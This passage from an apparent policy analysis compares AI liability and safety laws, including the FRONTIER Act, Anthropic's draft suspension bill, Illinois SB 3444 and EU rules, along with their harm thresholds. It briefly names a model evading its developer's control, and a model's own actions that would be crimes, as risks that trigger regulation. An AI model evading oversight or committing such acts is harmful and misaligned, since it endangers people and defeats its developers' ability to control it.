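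*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in September. The office of Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began to rewrite it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws, require more incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes.

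Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed in October, uses almost the same thresholds to limit when the government may intervene. A federal judge could suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers would have to test their models and have independent evaluators assess them.

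The requirement that the risk be imminent has the same weakness as the usual test for an injunction. A model with a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage over the next year would cause $10 billion of expected harm, but a judge might not consider the danger imminent. The draft would also bar every other part of the federal government from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this restriction. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that American export controls cut off access to two of the company's models from June 12 to June 30. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

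### A shield for the largest disasters

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have used a similar threshold to limit what victims could recover. A developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm" unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a model caused or made possible in certain ways. These included the creation of a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon and actions by the model itself that would be crimes if a person committed them.

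To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. The protocol had to describe the developer's safeguards, but the bill set no minimum standard for them. A developer could instead qualify by accepting certain European safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

Under the shield, a careless developer whose model did $900 million of damage by committing a crime would have owed all of it, but would have owed nothing if the damage reached $1 billion. This would cost victims little if the developer were bankrupt anyway, but it would also protect a company that could easily pay $10 billion. In the running example, such a company would lose its financial reason to take the $50 million precaution, as long as omitting it was careless but not reckless and the company's own protocol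 did not promise it.

OpenAI supported the bill (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). PPC Land (2026) described this as a shift for a company that had mostly opposed restrictive bills. An official of the Secure AI project said that 90 percent of people his group had polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). An advocacy group's poll is weak evidence, but the bill did stall when the state Senate sent it back to its original committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

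Other bills would make it easier to sue. The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers that fail to take reasonable care. A separate Illinois bill, *SB3590* (2026), would also apply product liability to AI developers.

### Europe's two tracks

The European Union keeps prevention and compensation in separate laws. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, which can include a single death. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American bills' threshold. The European Commission can fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher,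 and can order them to withdraw a model.

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove negligence. In some cases courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful behaviour. Governments and the European Parliament could not agree on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers part of the gap. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective AI system does not have to show that anyone was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually sue the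 importer or the manufacturer's EU representative.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A family could use it after a chatbot contributed to a suicide. Only individuals can claim, so a company could not use it to recover the cost of investigating an intrusion. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. In most cases a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, since some of the worst failures may be ones that nobody knows how to detect.

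| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Before harm | After harm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Published safety framework | Incident reports and fines | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Published safety framework | Incident reports and fines | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in the 2025 version |
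| Illinois SB 3444 | Stalled | Published protocol and test report, as conditions of the shield | No liability without intent or recklessness | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act | In the House, being rewritten | Safety framework, audits and licensed assessors | Incident reports | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
| Anthropic's draft | Not yet a bill | Testing, outside evaluators and suspension by a judge | Incident reports | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, and imminent |
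| EU AI Act | In force in stages | Testing and risk reduction | Incident reports, fines and withdrawal of models | No fixed number of deaths or amount of damage |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from December 9 | None | Damages without proof of carelessness | None |

California can fine a developer that ignores its own safety framework, and a European court can order compensation for harm from a defective model. But neither California's law nor the European directive requires developers to carry the insurance that Weil proposed, or to show in some other way that they could pay for a disaster, before they release a model. Victims and taxpayers would therefore still bear most of the losses from the largest disasters. Whether those disasters happen depends on how good developers' precautions are and how closely anyone checks them.
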